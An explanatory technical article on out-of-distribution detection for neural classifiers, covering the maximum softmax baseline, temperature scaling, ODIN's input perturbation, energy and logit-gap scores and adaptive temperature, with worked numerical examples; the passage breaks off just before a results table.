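# ODIN, temperature scaling and outlier exposure: detecting out-of-distribution inputs after training, and whether the gains add up

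## What an out-of-distribution detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained on photographs of cats, dogs, horses and trucks gives one of those four labels even to an airplane or random noise. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, relate the problem to the closed-set assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Deployed systems regularly receive data that violate this assumption, often with no visible sign of failure. For example, a diagnostic model may label an unfamiliar scan with high confidence even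 though a doctor should have reviewed it.

An OOD detector is an extra test that runs alongside the classifier. It computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If the input passes, the classifier's label stands. If it fails, the system can withhold the label, ask a person or fall back on another sensor. The detector does not identify the unfamiliar object.

In the standard setting, an input is OOD when its true class is not one of the training classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which sets the rules of a widely used benchmark, therefore counts a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a dog classifier. It also distinguishes near-OOD data, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD data, which clearly do not. Researchers in open-set recognition study almost the same problem, usually testing on held-out classes of a single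 dataset. Anomaly detection differs more, since its training data may already contain some of the anomalies.

### From logits to a decision

The last layer of a classifier gives each class i a raw score f_i(x) for the input x, known as a logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest softmax probability the classifier assigns to any class, max_i p_i(x). An MSP detector accepts an input x as in-distribution if its MSP is at or above a threshold δ, and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

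Suppose the four-class network above produces the following logits for four photographs, and its operator sets δ at 0.80.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Horse | Truck | MSP | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | accept |
| A cat and a dog on one sofa | 4 | 4.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | flag |
| An airplane in the sky | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.63 | flag |
| An airplane on a runway | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.99 | accept |

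The detector handles the dog and the flying airplane correctly. It wrongly rejects the sofa picture, which shows two familiar animals, and it accepts the parked airplane as a truck. Raising the threshold δ enough to reject the parked airplane would also reject the dog. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so the detector's quality depends on how well the score ranks in-distribution inputs above out-of-distribution ones.

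Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant to all four logits leaves every probability unchanged, so the MSP depends only on the differences between them. Some later scores, such as the maximum logit, also depend on the overall level.

### Two measures of a detector

Both common measures treat in-distribution inputs as the positive class here, so the true positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs the detector accepts. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

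AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the MSP on a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10. With crops from the TinyImageNet collection as OOD data, AUROC was 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that the detector accepted about a third of the OOD images as in-distribution. With the same OOD data and a DenseNet trained on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, AUROC was 83.0% and FPR95 was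 67.8%. Some papers, including OpenOOD v1.5, treat OOD as the positive class, which doesn't affect AUROC but changes what FPR95 means.

### The softmax baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the MSP the field's reference point. It reported that correctly classified examples tend to have a higher maximum probability than misclassified or OOD examples. The detector therefore takes a network with ordinary training and ranks inputs by their maximum probability.

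Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this on images, text and speech. A CIFAR-10 classifier separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and a CIFAR-100 classifier did so with an AUROC of 91%. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. Results were weaker when the out-of-distribution data resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal had an AUROC of 61% on weblog text, which is similar in style to newswire.

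The same experiments show why the MSP shouldn't be read as the probability that a prediction is correct. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average maximum probability of 91%, but the AUROC against that noise was 90% because real digits generally scored even higher. For typeface letters, the average was 92% and the AUROC was 85%. A detector can still use these scores because it needs only their ordering, which remains informative.

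Later scores have not made the MSP baseline obsolete, but how many beat it depends on the benchmark. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results, only four of the nineteen other post-training scores beat the MSP's near-OOD AUROC of 88.03% on CIFAR-10. On far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, fourteen of eighteen other scores beat the MSP's 85.23%, and the best reached 95.74%. A paper proposing a new detector should therefore at least report the MSP's result on the same network, and beating the MSP on one benchmark is only weak evidence that the detector will beat it on another.

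### Why overconfidence limits the baseline

Part of the problem is the softmax's exponential, since Hendrycks and Gimpel note that small additions to the logits can change the output distribution substantially. In the example above, adding 2 to the truck logit of the flying airplane raises its MSP from 0.63 to 0.93, so the detector accepts it. Near-uniform outputs are rare even for inputs that belong to no class.

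Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the stronger result that, for almost every input x, a ReLU network's largest class probability tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a growing factor α. ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero, divide the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Once α is large enough, αx stays in a single region, where the logits change linearly with α. The gap between the largest logit and the rest then grows without limit, which drives the largest probability towards 1. The theorem assumes only the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear weights in that region.

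Dividing the logits by a fixed number cannot fix this, because the gaps between logits grow without limit. Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques working on the classifier's output cannot identify such inputs as OOD. Their theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. For image classifiers, the narrower lesson is that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall as inputs move away from the training data.

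A different objection holds even for a network with well-behaved probabilities. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate uncertainty about which known label fits from uncertainty about whether any known label fits. The MSP measures only label uncertainty. The sofa picture has plenty of it and is in-distribution, while the parked airplane has almost none and is OOD. Li and colleagues found both kinds of error in practice:

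- ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several valid labels were hard to tell from OOD images, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.
- Pictures of striped textures drew about the same uncertainty from the networks as ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance.
- Across 14 image models, scores computed from the logits had an average FPR95 above 60%.
- A language model with 96.3% accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another let through more than 90% of the examples from two other text datasets at the 95% setting.

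They also argue that no score can recover a distinction the network never learned. A classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs without learning features that set airplanes apart. To estimate how much is lost this way, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. It still couldn't fully separate the harder sets, and with the largest model they tried, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. A linear classifier is only a proxy for the best possible detector, so this figure is an estimate, not a strict bound. Still, the argument is a reason to change the network as well as the score.

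### Post-training detectors and training methods

A post-training detector, often called "post-hoc" in the literature, computes its score from a finished network without changing the weights. The MSP is the simplest of these detectors, and ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, adds a temperature and a small change to the input. Other detectors use the network's internal features. For example, the Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the average for each class. Training methods do change the weights. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) introduced the most prominent of them, outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a separate set of outliers.

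The two kinds of method make different demands on whoever builds the system.

| Method | Needed to compute the score | Gradients | Outlier data | Changes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Output probabilities | None | None | No |
| ODIN | Logits | With respect to the input | A sample for tuning | No |
| Mahalanobis detector | Internal features and training-set statistics | With respect to the input | A sample for tuning | No |
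| Outlier exposure | Output probabilities | With respect to the weights, in training | An auxiliary training set | Yes |

These requirements often determine which detector a team can use. A team that receives only output probabilities from a supplier can compute the MSP but cannot take a gradient through the model. A team that has the weights but lacks the resources to retrain the model can use any of the post-training detectors. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, add that leaving the network unchanged preserves its accuracy on familiar inputs. They also describe post-hoc methods as needing no prior exposure to OOD data, which is true of the scoring rule, but its settings are sometimes chosen using OOD data. In their experiments, they tuned detectors on a validation set that included OOD samples.

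Papers differ on how to separate training-time from post-training methods. *AP-OOD* (2026) treats outlier exposure as a third group, apart from other training-time methods. *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati, 2019) discusses the MSP baseline under training methods, although it involves only ordinary classifier training. It is clearer to classify methods by whether they change the weights, and by that test the MSP is a post-training detector.

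The two kinds of method can be combined. A network trained with outlier exposure still needs a detection score. Salehi and colleagues list the MSP as the usual one, but an engineer can use ODIN or a feature-based detector instead. According to *MARVEL* (2026), training that gives the network better-structured features helps post-hoc detectors, which would suggest that the gains add up.

Evidence from other changes to training is less reassuring. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-training detectors on 56 ImageNet models with the same architecture but different training, none of it optimised for OOD detection. On average, detection improved as classification accuracy rose to about 76%, the standard model's level, then declined slightly as newer training recipes raised accuracy further. The decline was large for some detectors and negligible for others. They found that aggressive regularisation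 narrowed the range of the largest logits, which increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Zhang and colleagues report that changing how a network is trained can help or hurt the same detector, ASH, which prunes and rescales the network's internal activations before scoring. On ImageNet-1K, the AugMix augmentation raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.47 points with the MSP and by 3.99 points with ASH, the better of the two scores. On a 200-class subset, RegMixup, which trains partly on blended images, raised the MSP from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH from 82.38% to 79.38%. These results show that gains measured on separate networks in two papers can't simply be added together. They don't settle whether a post-training detector still improves detection on a network fine-tuned on outliers, because AugMix and RegMixup are augmentation methods, not outlier exposure.

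## Rescaling the softmax with a temperature

The simplest way to rescore a finished network is to divide every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

The detection score is still the largest class probability, S(x; T) = max_i S_i(x; T), and at T = 1 it equals the MSP. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits and spreads probability more evenly across the classes. Each of the N classes approaches a probability of 1/N as T grows, while the probability of the class with the largest logit approaches 1 as T falls towards zero. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, rises with temperature between these extremes.

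### Why the label stays the same and the ranking changes

Dividing all of an input's logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class and the classifier's accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro show that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

A detector, however, compares one input with another, and that order can change. Let ŷ be the predicted class and let Δ_i = f_ŷ(x) − f_i(x) be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(f_ŷ(x)/T) gives

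S(x; T) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠ŷ} exp(−Δ_i/T))

The score depends on all the gaps between the largest logit and the others, and the temperature determines how much each gap affects it. For example, a four-class network might give input A logits of (8, 6, 0, 0), with gaps of 2, 8 and 8, and input B logits of (5, 1, 1, 1), with three gaps of 4.

| Temperature | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
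| 1 | 0.880 | 0.948 | B |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.711 | A |
| 1000 | 0.25113 | 0.25075 | A |

The order flips at a temperature of about 1.99. At T = 1, A's two distant classes add almost nothing to the sum, because exp(−8) is only 0.0003, so the close runner-up determines the score. At T = 1000, the exponential is almost linear, so the large gaps count in proportion to their size. Inputs are ranked by the gap to the runner-up at very low temperatures and by the average gap at very high ones. Whether the flip helps depends on which input is OOD.

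With two classes there is nothing to reweigh. Only one gap Δ exists, and the score is

S(x; T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

For any fixed T this increases with Δ, so the input with the larger gap always scores higher. AUROC and FPR95 are therefore the same at every temperature, and temperature alone cannot improve a detector built on a two-class network.

Tempering can be done without the logits. Mattei and Loureiro point out that raising each class probability to the power 1/T and renormalising gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. A team that receives only output probabilities can therefore compute a high-temperature score, as long as the supplier returns the probability of every class to enough decimal places.

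### What the score measures at high temperature

Liang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to explain why a high temperature helps ODIN. When the gaps are small compared with T,

exp(−Δ_i/T) ≈ 1 − Δ_i/T + Δ_i²/(2T²)

Summing this over all N classes, with a gap of zero for the predicted class, turns the score into

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (N − (1/T) Σ_i Δ_i + (1/(2T²)) Σ_i Δ_i²)

Two averages over the other N − 1 classes simplify the expression. U1 is the mean logit gap, and U2 is the mean squared gap:

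U1(x) = (1/(N−1)) Σ_{i≠ŷ} Δ_i

U2(x) = (1/(N−1)) Σ_{i≠ŷ} Δ_i²

Substituting them gives

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (N − ((N−1)/T) · (U1 − U2/(2T)))

Since N and T are the same for every input, the ranking depends only on U1 − U2/(2T). The score rises with U1 and falls with U2, but U2 matters less as T grows. Input A has U1 = 6 and U2 = 44, while B has U1 = 4 and U2 = 16. At T = 1000 the expression is 5.978 for A and 3.992 for B, almost exactly their U1 values. At T = 1 the approximation does not apply because the gaps are larger than the temperature.

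Reducing the influence of U2 helps because of a pattern Liang and colleagues observed in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In-distribution images tended to have a larger U1 than OOD images. Among images with similar U1, the in-distribution ones also tended to have a larger U2, which lowers their score. U2 equals U1² plus the variance of the gaps, so at a given U1 it measures how unevenly the other logits are spread. A dog photograph, for example, produced a high logit for dog, a fairly high one for cat and a much lower one for truck. An OOD image from TinyImageNet also had one large logit, but its remaining logits were close together. An ordinary softmax gives the dog photograph a lower score because it resembles a cat, and a high temperature mostly removes this effect.

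Their Proposition 1 describes what happens as T keeps growing. Without input perturbation, the detection error at a 95% true positive rate converges to a constant that depends only on U1 and the two data distributions. Detection error here means the share of all inputs, in-distribution and OOD, that the detector judges wrongly. The proof uses the limit

T · (N − 1/S(x; T)) → (N−1) · U1(x) as T → ∞

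For a fixed T, the left side increases with the score, so it ranks inputs the same way. The right side depends only on U1. The detector therefore approaches a threshold on U1, and its error approaches the error of that threshold.

The proposition does not guarantee that this limiting error is lower than the error at T = 1, so any improvement has to be shown experimentally. In most of their tests, Liang and colleagues combined temperature with input perturbation. But when they tested CIFAR-10 networks on cropped LSUN scene photographs, their tuning set the perturbation to zero, so the whole gain came from T = 1000. FPR95 fell from 39.3% to 8.7% on a DenseNet and from 35.0% to 21.8% on a Wide ResNet. The same temperature can therefore help one network much more than another trained on the same data.

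Gains levelled off above about T = 100 on their CIFAR-10 networks. The expansion suggests why. If every gap is about 10, then U1 is 10 and U2 is 100, so the correction U2/(2T) is 0.5 at T = 100, or 5% of U1. Raising T to 1000 can remove no more than that 5%.

A high temperature was not always the best choice. When Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data, tuning selected T = 1 on all three architectures. One likely reason is that rescaling cannot separate two inputs with the same logits, and they show that the DenseNet gave quite similar outputs for an apple, which was a training class, and a red pepper, which was not.

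High-temperature scores also lie very close to 1/N, like the 0.25113 and 0.25075 in the example. Raising T therefore requires a new threshold, and low-precision arithmetic could erase the differences between inputs. Computing U1 directly from the logits avoids the rounding problem and ranks inputs as the infinite-temperature limit does.

### Calibration uses a different temperature

Temperature scaling is better known as a method for calibration, which makes a classifier's confidence match its accuracy. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), who give this example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a small, older network, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its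 average confidence was well above its accuracy.

To correct such overconfidence, an engineer holds out labelled in-distribution examples (x_k, y_k) and chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood,

L(T) = −(1/n) Σ_k log S_{y_k}(x_k; T)

The loss is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Mattei and Loureiro show that it is convex in 1/T, so T is easy to fit. At the minimum, the average loss equals the average loss expected under the tempered model's own probabilities. If the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit makes the network ever more confident. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen when the held-out set is too small.

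Temperatures fitted in this way are usually far below ODIN's 1000. *STAMP* (2026), a method for predicting how well models generalise to new data, fitted T on 2,000 held-out ImageNet images for each of a range of models. The highest value among the models with working classifiers was 1.37. At T = 1000, a ten-class network's confidence is roughly 10% for every input. The DenseNet that Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was about 95% accurate, so a temperature that worked well for detection made its probabilities useless as estimates of accuracy.

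Good calibration does not imply good detection either. The likelihood fit uses only in-distribution examples, and Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data share one distribution, so the fit gives no reason to expect low confidence on OOD inputs. Detection also depends on how inputs rank by confidence, and a classifier can be well calibrated without ranking them usefully. For example, a classifier with 80% accuracy that reported 0.8 for every input would be perfectly calibrated, but its score could not distinguish one input from another. In the two-class case above, calibration can change every probability without changing the ranking.

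*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) shows that a well-calibrated classifier can still be weak at OOD detection. Its classifier, which includes temperature scaling after training, had an expected calibration error of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, against 0.044 to 0.102 for the methods it was compared with. This error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions. The classifier's AUROC for OOD detection was only 0.802. Its architecture differs from that of an ordinary network, so the result does not isolate the effect of temperature.

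### Scores that keep the size of the logits

No temperature can restore the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards, but two other post-training scores keep it. The maximum-logit score takes the largest logit as it is:

M(x) = max_i f_i(x)

The energy score combines all the logits:

E(x; T) = T · log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

Higher values indicate in-distribution inputs for both, though some papers define energy with the opposite sign. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses energy as a baseline with T fixed at 1, a common choice.

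At T = 1, the three scores are related by E(x) = M(x) − log MSP(x). If two inputs have the same largest logit, the one with the less certain label therefore gets the higher energy score. This is the opposite of how the MSP ranks them, and it can help with images that fit several known classes. The term −log MSP(x) lies between 0 and log N (about 2.3 with ten classes), so energy and the maximum logit often rank inputs similarly.

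The four photographs from the earlier example, with the same made-up logits, show how the scores differ.

| Photograph | MSP | U1 | Maximum logit | Energy, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.97 | 5.00 | 6.0 | 6.03 |
| A cat and a dog on one sofa | 0.53 | 2.53 | 4.2 | 4.83 |
| An airplane in the sky | 0.63 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.96 |
| An airplane on a runway | 0.99 | 5.67 | 6.0 | 6.01 |

The MSP ranks the sofa picture below the flying airplane. U1 corrects that order, and therefore so does a high temperature. The two scores that keep the logit level also correct it. All four scores rank the parked airplane at or near the top because its logits look like those of an ordinary truck.

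Temperature affects these scores differently from the softmax. Dividing every logit by the same T cannot change the maximum-logit ranking. For energy, a low T brings the score close to the maximum logit, while for large T it is approximately

E(x; T) ≈ T · log N + (1/N) Σ_i f_i(x)

At a high temperature, an energy detector's ranking of inputs depends on their average logit, which may contain little useful information. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that the average logit was often similar for in-distribution and OOD inputs. ODIN's T = 1000 is therefore a poor default for an energy detector.

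Scores that keep the overall level of the logits, such as the maximum logit and energy, do not reliably improve on the MSP. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Liang, Hou and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 89.83% for the MSP, 89.90% for the maximum logit and 90.00% for energy across six OOD datasets. The three detectors look equivalent by AUROC, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the MSP let through 37.2% of OOD images (FPR95), compared with about 48.2% for each of the other two.

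### Recent tests of temperature

The same paper by Liang, Hou and colleagues is relevant to the high-temperature limit because the full form of their detector, LogitGap, is exactly U1, the average difference between the largest logit and the others. They also tried a version that uses only the N largest logits, because the logits of the least likely classes overlapped heavily between in-distribution and OOD images.

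LogitGap was tested with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions. With a hundred ImageNet classes as the in-distribution data, LogitGap restricted to the top fifth of the logits had an average FPR95 of 44.2%, compared with 49.9% for a tempered softmax. FPR95 got worse when LogitGap used either very few logits or nearly all of them. A very high temperature gives every class's gap the same weight, so this result suggests that such a temperature can be a poor choice when most classes are unrelated to the image.

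Liang, Hou and colleagues also claim that LogitGap's advantage over the tempered softmax grows with temperature. That conflicts with Proposition 1 for the full version of LogitGap. As T increases, the softmax ranking converges to the U1 ranking, so the difference between the two detectors should disappear when both accept the same share of in-distribution inputs.

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, LogitGap had an average FPR95 of 34.9%, slightly better than the MSP's 37.2%, while ODIN had 63.8%. ODIN's original gains therefore can't be assumed to carry over to another network, but ODIN also perturbs the input, so temperature may not be the cause of its poor result. LogitGap's small gain is not clear evidence for U1, because if the one-fifth rule also applied to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the score would use only the gap between the top two logits, which is the low-temperature limit.

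Outside image classification, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (2026) varied the temperature on a dataset of wireless signals and other sensor data. FPR95 reached 61.2% at T = 0.1, where the softmax gave OOD inputs nearly the same high confidence as in-distribution ones. Raising T to 100 separated the two groups better than T = 0.1 or the unscaled baseline. ODIN also found that a higher temperature improves detection, but one dataset is not enough to establish how widely the wireless result holds.

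The effect of a given T depends on the scale of the logits. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that T = 0.01 worked best for its CLIP-based detector. CLIP's scores are cosine similarities, typically about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatch. Dividing that gap of 0.2 by 0.01 gives 20, a large difference inside a softmax. At T = 1 the gap would stay at 0.2, and the softmax would behave much like an ordinary classifier's at high temperature. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) tried values from 0.001 to 2.0 on several CLIP models and found that performance was not sensitive to temperature within a certain range. Both detectors compare images with additional text labels or prompts for unfamiliar content, so their best temperatures may not suit a plain softmax score.

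The argument for a high temperature is specific to the softmax score. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) tested a detector based on the size of the network's gradients, and the detector's average FPR95 rose from 54.7% at T = 1 to 55.2% at T = 2 and 70.3% at T = 32. A team that switches to a different score therefore needs to test the temperature again.

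### A separate temperature for each input

A fixed temperature can only reweigh information already in the logits. *ATS* (adaptive temperature scaling), by Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, instead computes a temperature for each input from the network's intermediate layers. It is designed to give familiar inputs a low temperature and unfamiliar ones a high temperature, and it uses no OOD data for tuning.

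The method first records how the training images activate the network. For each of L layers spread across the network, it sets negative activations to zero and computes the average, μ_l(x). The training images give a cumulative distribution F_l, the share of them whose average is at or below a given value. For a new input, ATS then computes

p_l(x) = 2 · min(F_l(μ_l(x)), 1 − F_l(μ_l(x)))

T(x) = −2 Σ_l log p_l(x)

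The value p_l is small when a layer's average activation is unusually low or high. The sum follows Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such values across tests. ATS divides the logits by T(x) and passes the result to any score that uses logits. On data distributed like the training set, each layer adds about 2 to the temperature on average, so a network with 20 layers has an average temperature of about 40. An average activation outside the training range makes p_l zero and the temperature infinite, so an implementation needs a lower limit on p_l.

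At temperatures this high, the softmax score ranks inputs roughly by U1(x)/T(x), so an unfamiliar input can fall in the ranking even if its logits look ordinary. This also removes the two-class restriction, since two inputs with the same gap can now have different scores. SCALE, a detector described in *Catalyst* (2026), multiplies the activations just before the final layer by a factor that depends on the input, then computes the energy score. Because the final layer is linear, this is close to choosing a separate temperature for each input.

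On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, Krumpl and colleagues tested seven detectors with and without ATS on eight OOD datasets. ATS lowered the average FPR95 by 29.6 percentage points. For the MSP, FPR95 fell from 78.5% to 31.2%, and AUROC rose from 77.1% to 92.3%. ATS also lowered ODIN's FPR95 from 54.3% to 36.7%. It increased running time by about 5% to 12%, depending on the network.

Much of this improvement comes from the intermediate layers. When the adaptive temperature was used as a detection score without the logits, it had an FPR95 of 40.5% on the same network, compared with 78.5% for the MSP. Combining it with the logits lowered the FPR95 by about 9 more points. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using information that the final layer discards than for rescaling the softmax.

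ATS did worse on scene photographs from Places365, where the MSP's AUROC fell from 75.3% to 71.1%. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to overlap in content between those scenes and the CIFAR classes. Their largest gains were on far-OOD sets such as handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the average reduction in FPR95 was smaller, at 7.9 points, and varied by score. The MSP's FPR95 fell from 66.5% to 42.7%, but the energy score's FPR95 stayed at 63.5% and its AUROC dropped from 85.5% to 79.9%. The high-temperature approximation probably explains the energy score's result. After division by a large T(x), the score depends mainly on the average logit and loses much of the information in the largest one.

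## Perturbing the input before scoring

Besides temperature scaling, ODIN uses input perturbation, which changes each image slightly to raise its score and then runs the network again to get new logits. ODIN does this to both in-distribution and OOD images, so detection improves only if in-distribution scores rise by more than OOD scores.

### The ODIN procedure

Liang and colleagues define the perturbed image x̃ as

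x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T))

Here ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the input. For each colour value of each pixel, it gives the rate at which the log score changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change, and the two minus signs cancel, so the formula adds ε · sign(∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T)) to the image. The full detector works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image x and record the logits and the predicted class ŷ.
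2. Divide the logits by T, compute log S_ŷ(x; T) and backpropagate to get its gradient with respect to the image. The weights stay fixed.
3. Add ε to every colour value with a positive gradient and subtract ε from every value with a negative one. The result is x̃.
4. Run the network on x̃ and compute the softmax score S(x̃; T) at the same temperature.
5. Accept x as in-distribution if this score is above the threshold δ, and flag it otherwise.

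ODIN labels an accepted image using the unperturbed version, so the perturbation does not affect the classifier's accuracy. Setting ε to zero reduces the score to the temperature-scaled softmax, and also setting T to 1 reduces it to the MSP.

ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while the MSP needs a single forward pass. A backward pass that computes only the input gradient takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so ODIN does roughly three times as much arithmetic as the MSP. It also uses more memory, because the backward pass needs the network's intermediate activations.

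The steps are very small. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the best ε was 0.0014 on most OOD datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a third of the smallest brightness increment in an 8-bit image. Rounding x̃ back to 8 bits would restore the original image, so an implementation must keep it in floating point. The value of ε depends on how the software scales its inputs, so an engineer can't copy it from another system without checking that scale.

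Liang and colleagues adapted this step from an adversarial attack that slightly changes an image to lower the score of its true class, so that the network makes a wrong prediction. ODIN instead raises the score of whichever class the network already predicts, so it needs no true label. It does this even when the prediction is wrong, as it always is for an image from an unknown class.

### What the step adds to the score

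A first-order Taylor expansion gives the size of the increase. Let g = ∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T), and let η be any small change to the image. Then

log S_ŷ(x + η; T) ≈ log S_ŷ(x; T) + Σ_k g_k η_k

If no colour value may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every η_k equals ε · sign(g_k). Each term then contributes ε|g_k|, which gives

log S_ŷ(x̃; T) ≈ log S_ŷ(x; T) + ε · ‖g‖₁

The L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the perturbed score combines the original score with a measure of that score's sensitivity to small changes in the image. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* points out that ODIN uses the gradient only implicitly, since the final score still comes from the network's output.

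At a high temperature, the result can be written in terms of the mean logit gap U1. The approximation from the previous section gives

log S(x; T) ≈ −log N + ((N−1)/(NT)) · U1(x)

Its gradient is the gradient of U1 multiplied by the same constant. Substituting both into the expansion gives

log S(x̃; T) ≈ −log N + ((N−1)/(NT)) · [U1(x) + ε · ‖∇_x U1(x)‖₁]

Since N and T are the same for every image, ODIN approximately ranks images by U1(x) + ε · ‖∇_x U1(x)‖₁. Raising T further shrinks both terms by the same factor, so only ε controls the gradient term's relative weight.

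The dog and the parked airplane show how this could help. Their U1 values come from the earlier made-up logits, and the texture and all the gradient norms in this table are also invented.

| Image | U1 | L1 norm of U1's gradient | Approximate U1 after a step of ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog (in-distribution) | 5.00 | 2,000 | 7.00 |
| A striped texture (OOD) | 5.00 | 1,000 | 6.00 |
| An airplane on a runway (OOD) | 5.67 | 1,000 | 6.67 |

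In the high-temperature limit, temperature scaling alone cannot separate the dog from the texture because their U1 values are equal. The perturbation separates them by one point. It also raises the dog's score above the airplane's once ε exceeds about 0.00067. If the airplane's gradient norm were also 2,000, the airplane would still score higher at any ε for which the approximation holds.

The approximation fails when ε is too large. Liang and colleagues found that performance could then get worse, probably because the higher-order terms of the expansion were no longer small. A large enough step could also change the predicted class.

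Temperature affects the gradient as well as the score. Differentiating the softmax gives

∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T) = (1/T) · Σ_{i≠ŷ} S_i(x; T) · ∇_x Δ_i

where Δ_i is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class i. At T = 1, the dog photograph has an MSP of 0.97, so the weights S_i on its three gaps add up to only about 0.03. The less certain sofa picture has weights that add up to 0.47. An uncertain image can therefore gain more from the step simply because it is uncertain, which is unhelpful if OOD images tend to be the uncertain ones. At T = 1000, each weight is close to 1/4 for every image and this effect nearly disappears.

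### Evidence that familiar images have larger gradients

The method depends on a pattern that Liang and colleagues found with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10: in-distribution images tend to have a larger gradient norm than most OOD images. They also found this difference among images with the same softmax score, at both T = 1 and T = 1000. The second finding matters more, because a gradient norm that only tracked the score would provide no extra information.

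*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reverses the intuition behind ODIN's step, describing OOD inputs as more sensitive than in-distribution ones. If that were true, the step would raise OOD scores more than in-distribution scores and make detection worse. Liang and colleagues' measurements support the opposite pattern for their CIFAR-10 networks, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it for other networks or OOD data.

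### Results on CIFAR networks

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on a 100-layer DenseNet and on WRN-28-10, a 28-layer Wide ResNet. For each OOD dataset, they chose T and ε on 1,000 held-out images from that dataset and measured performance on the rest. The results therefore depend on having a sample of the OOD images in advance. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

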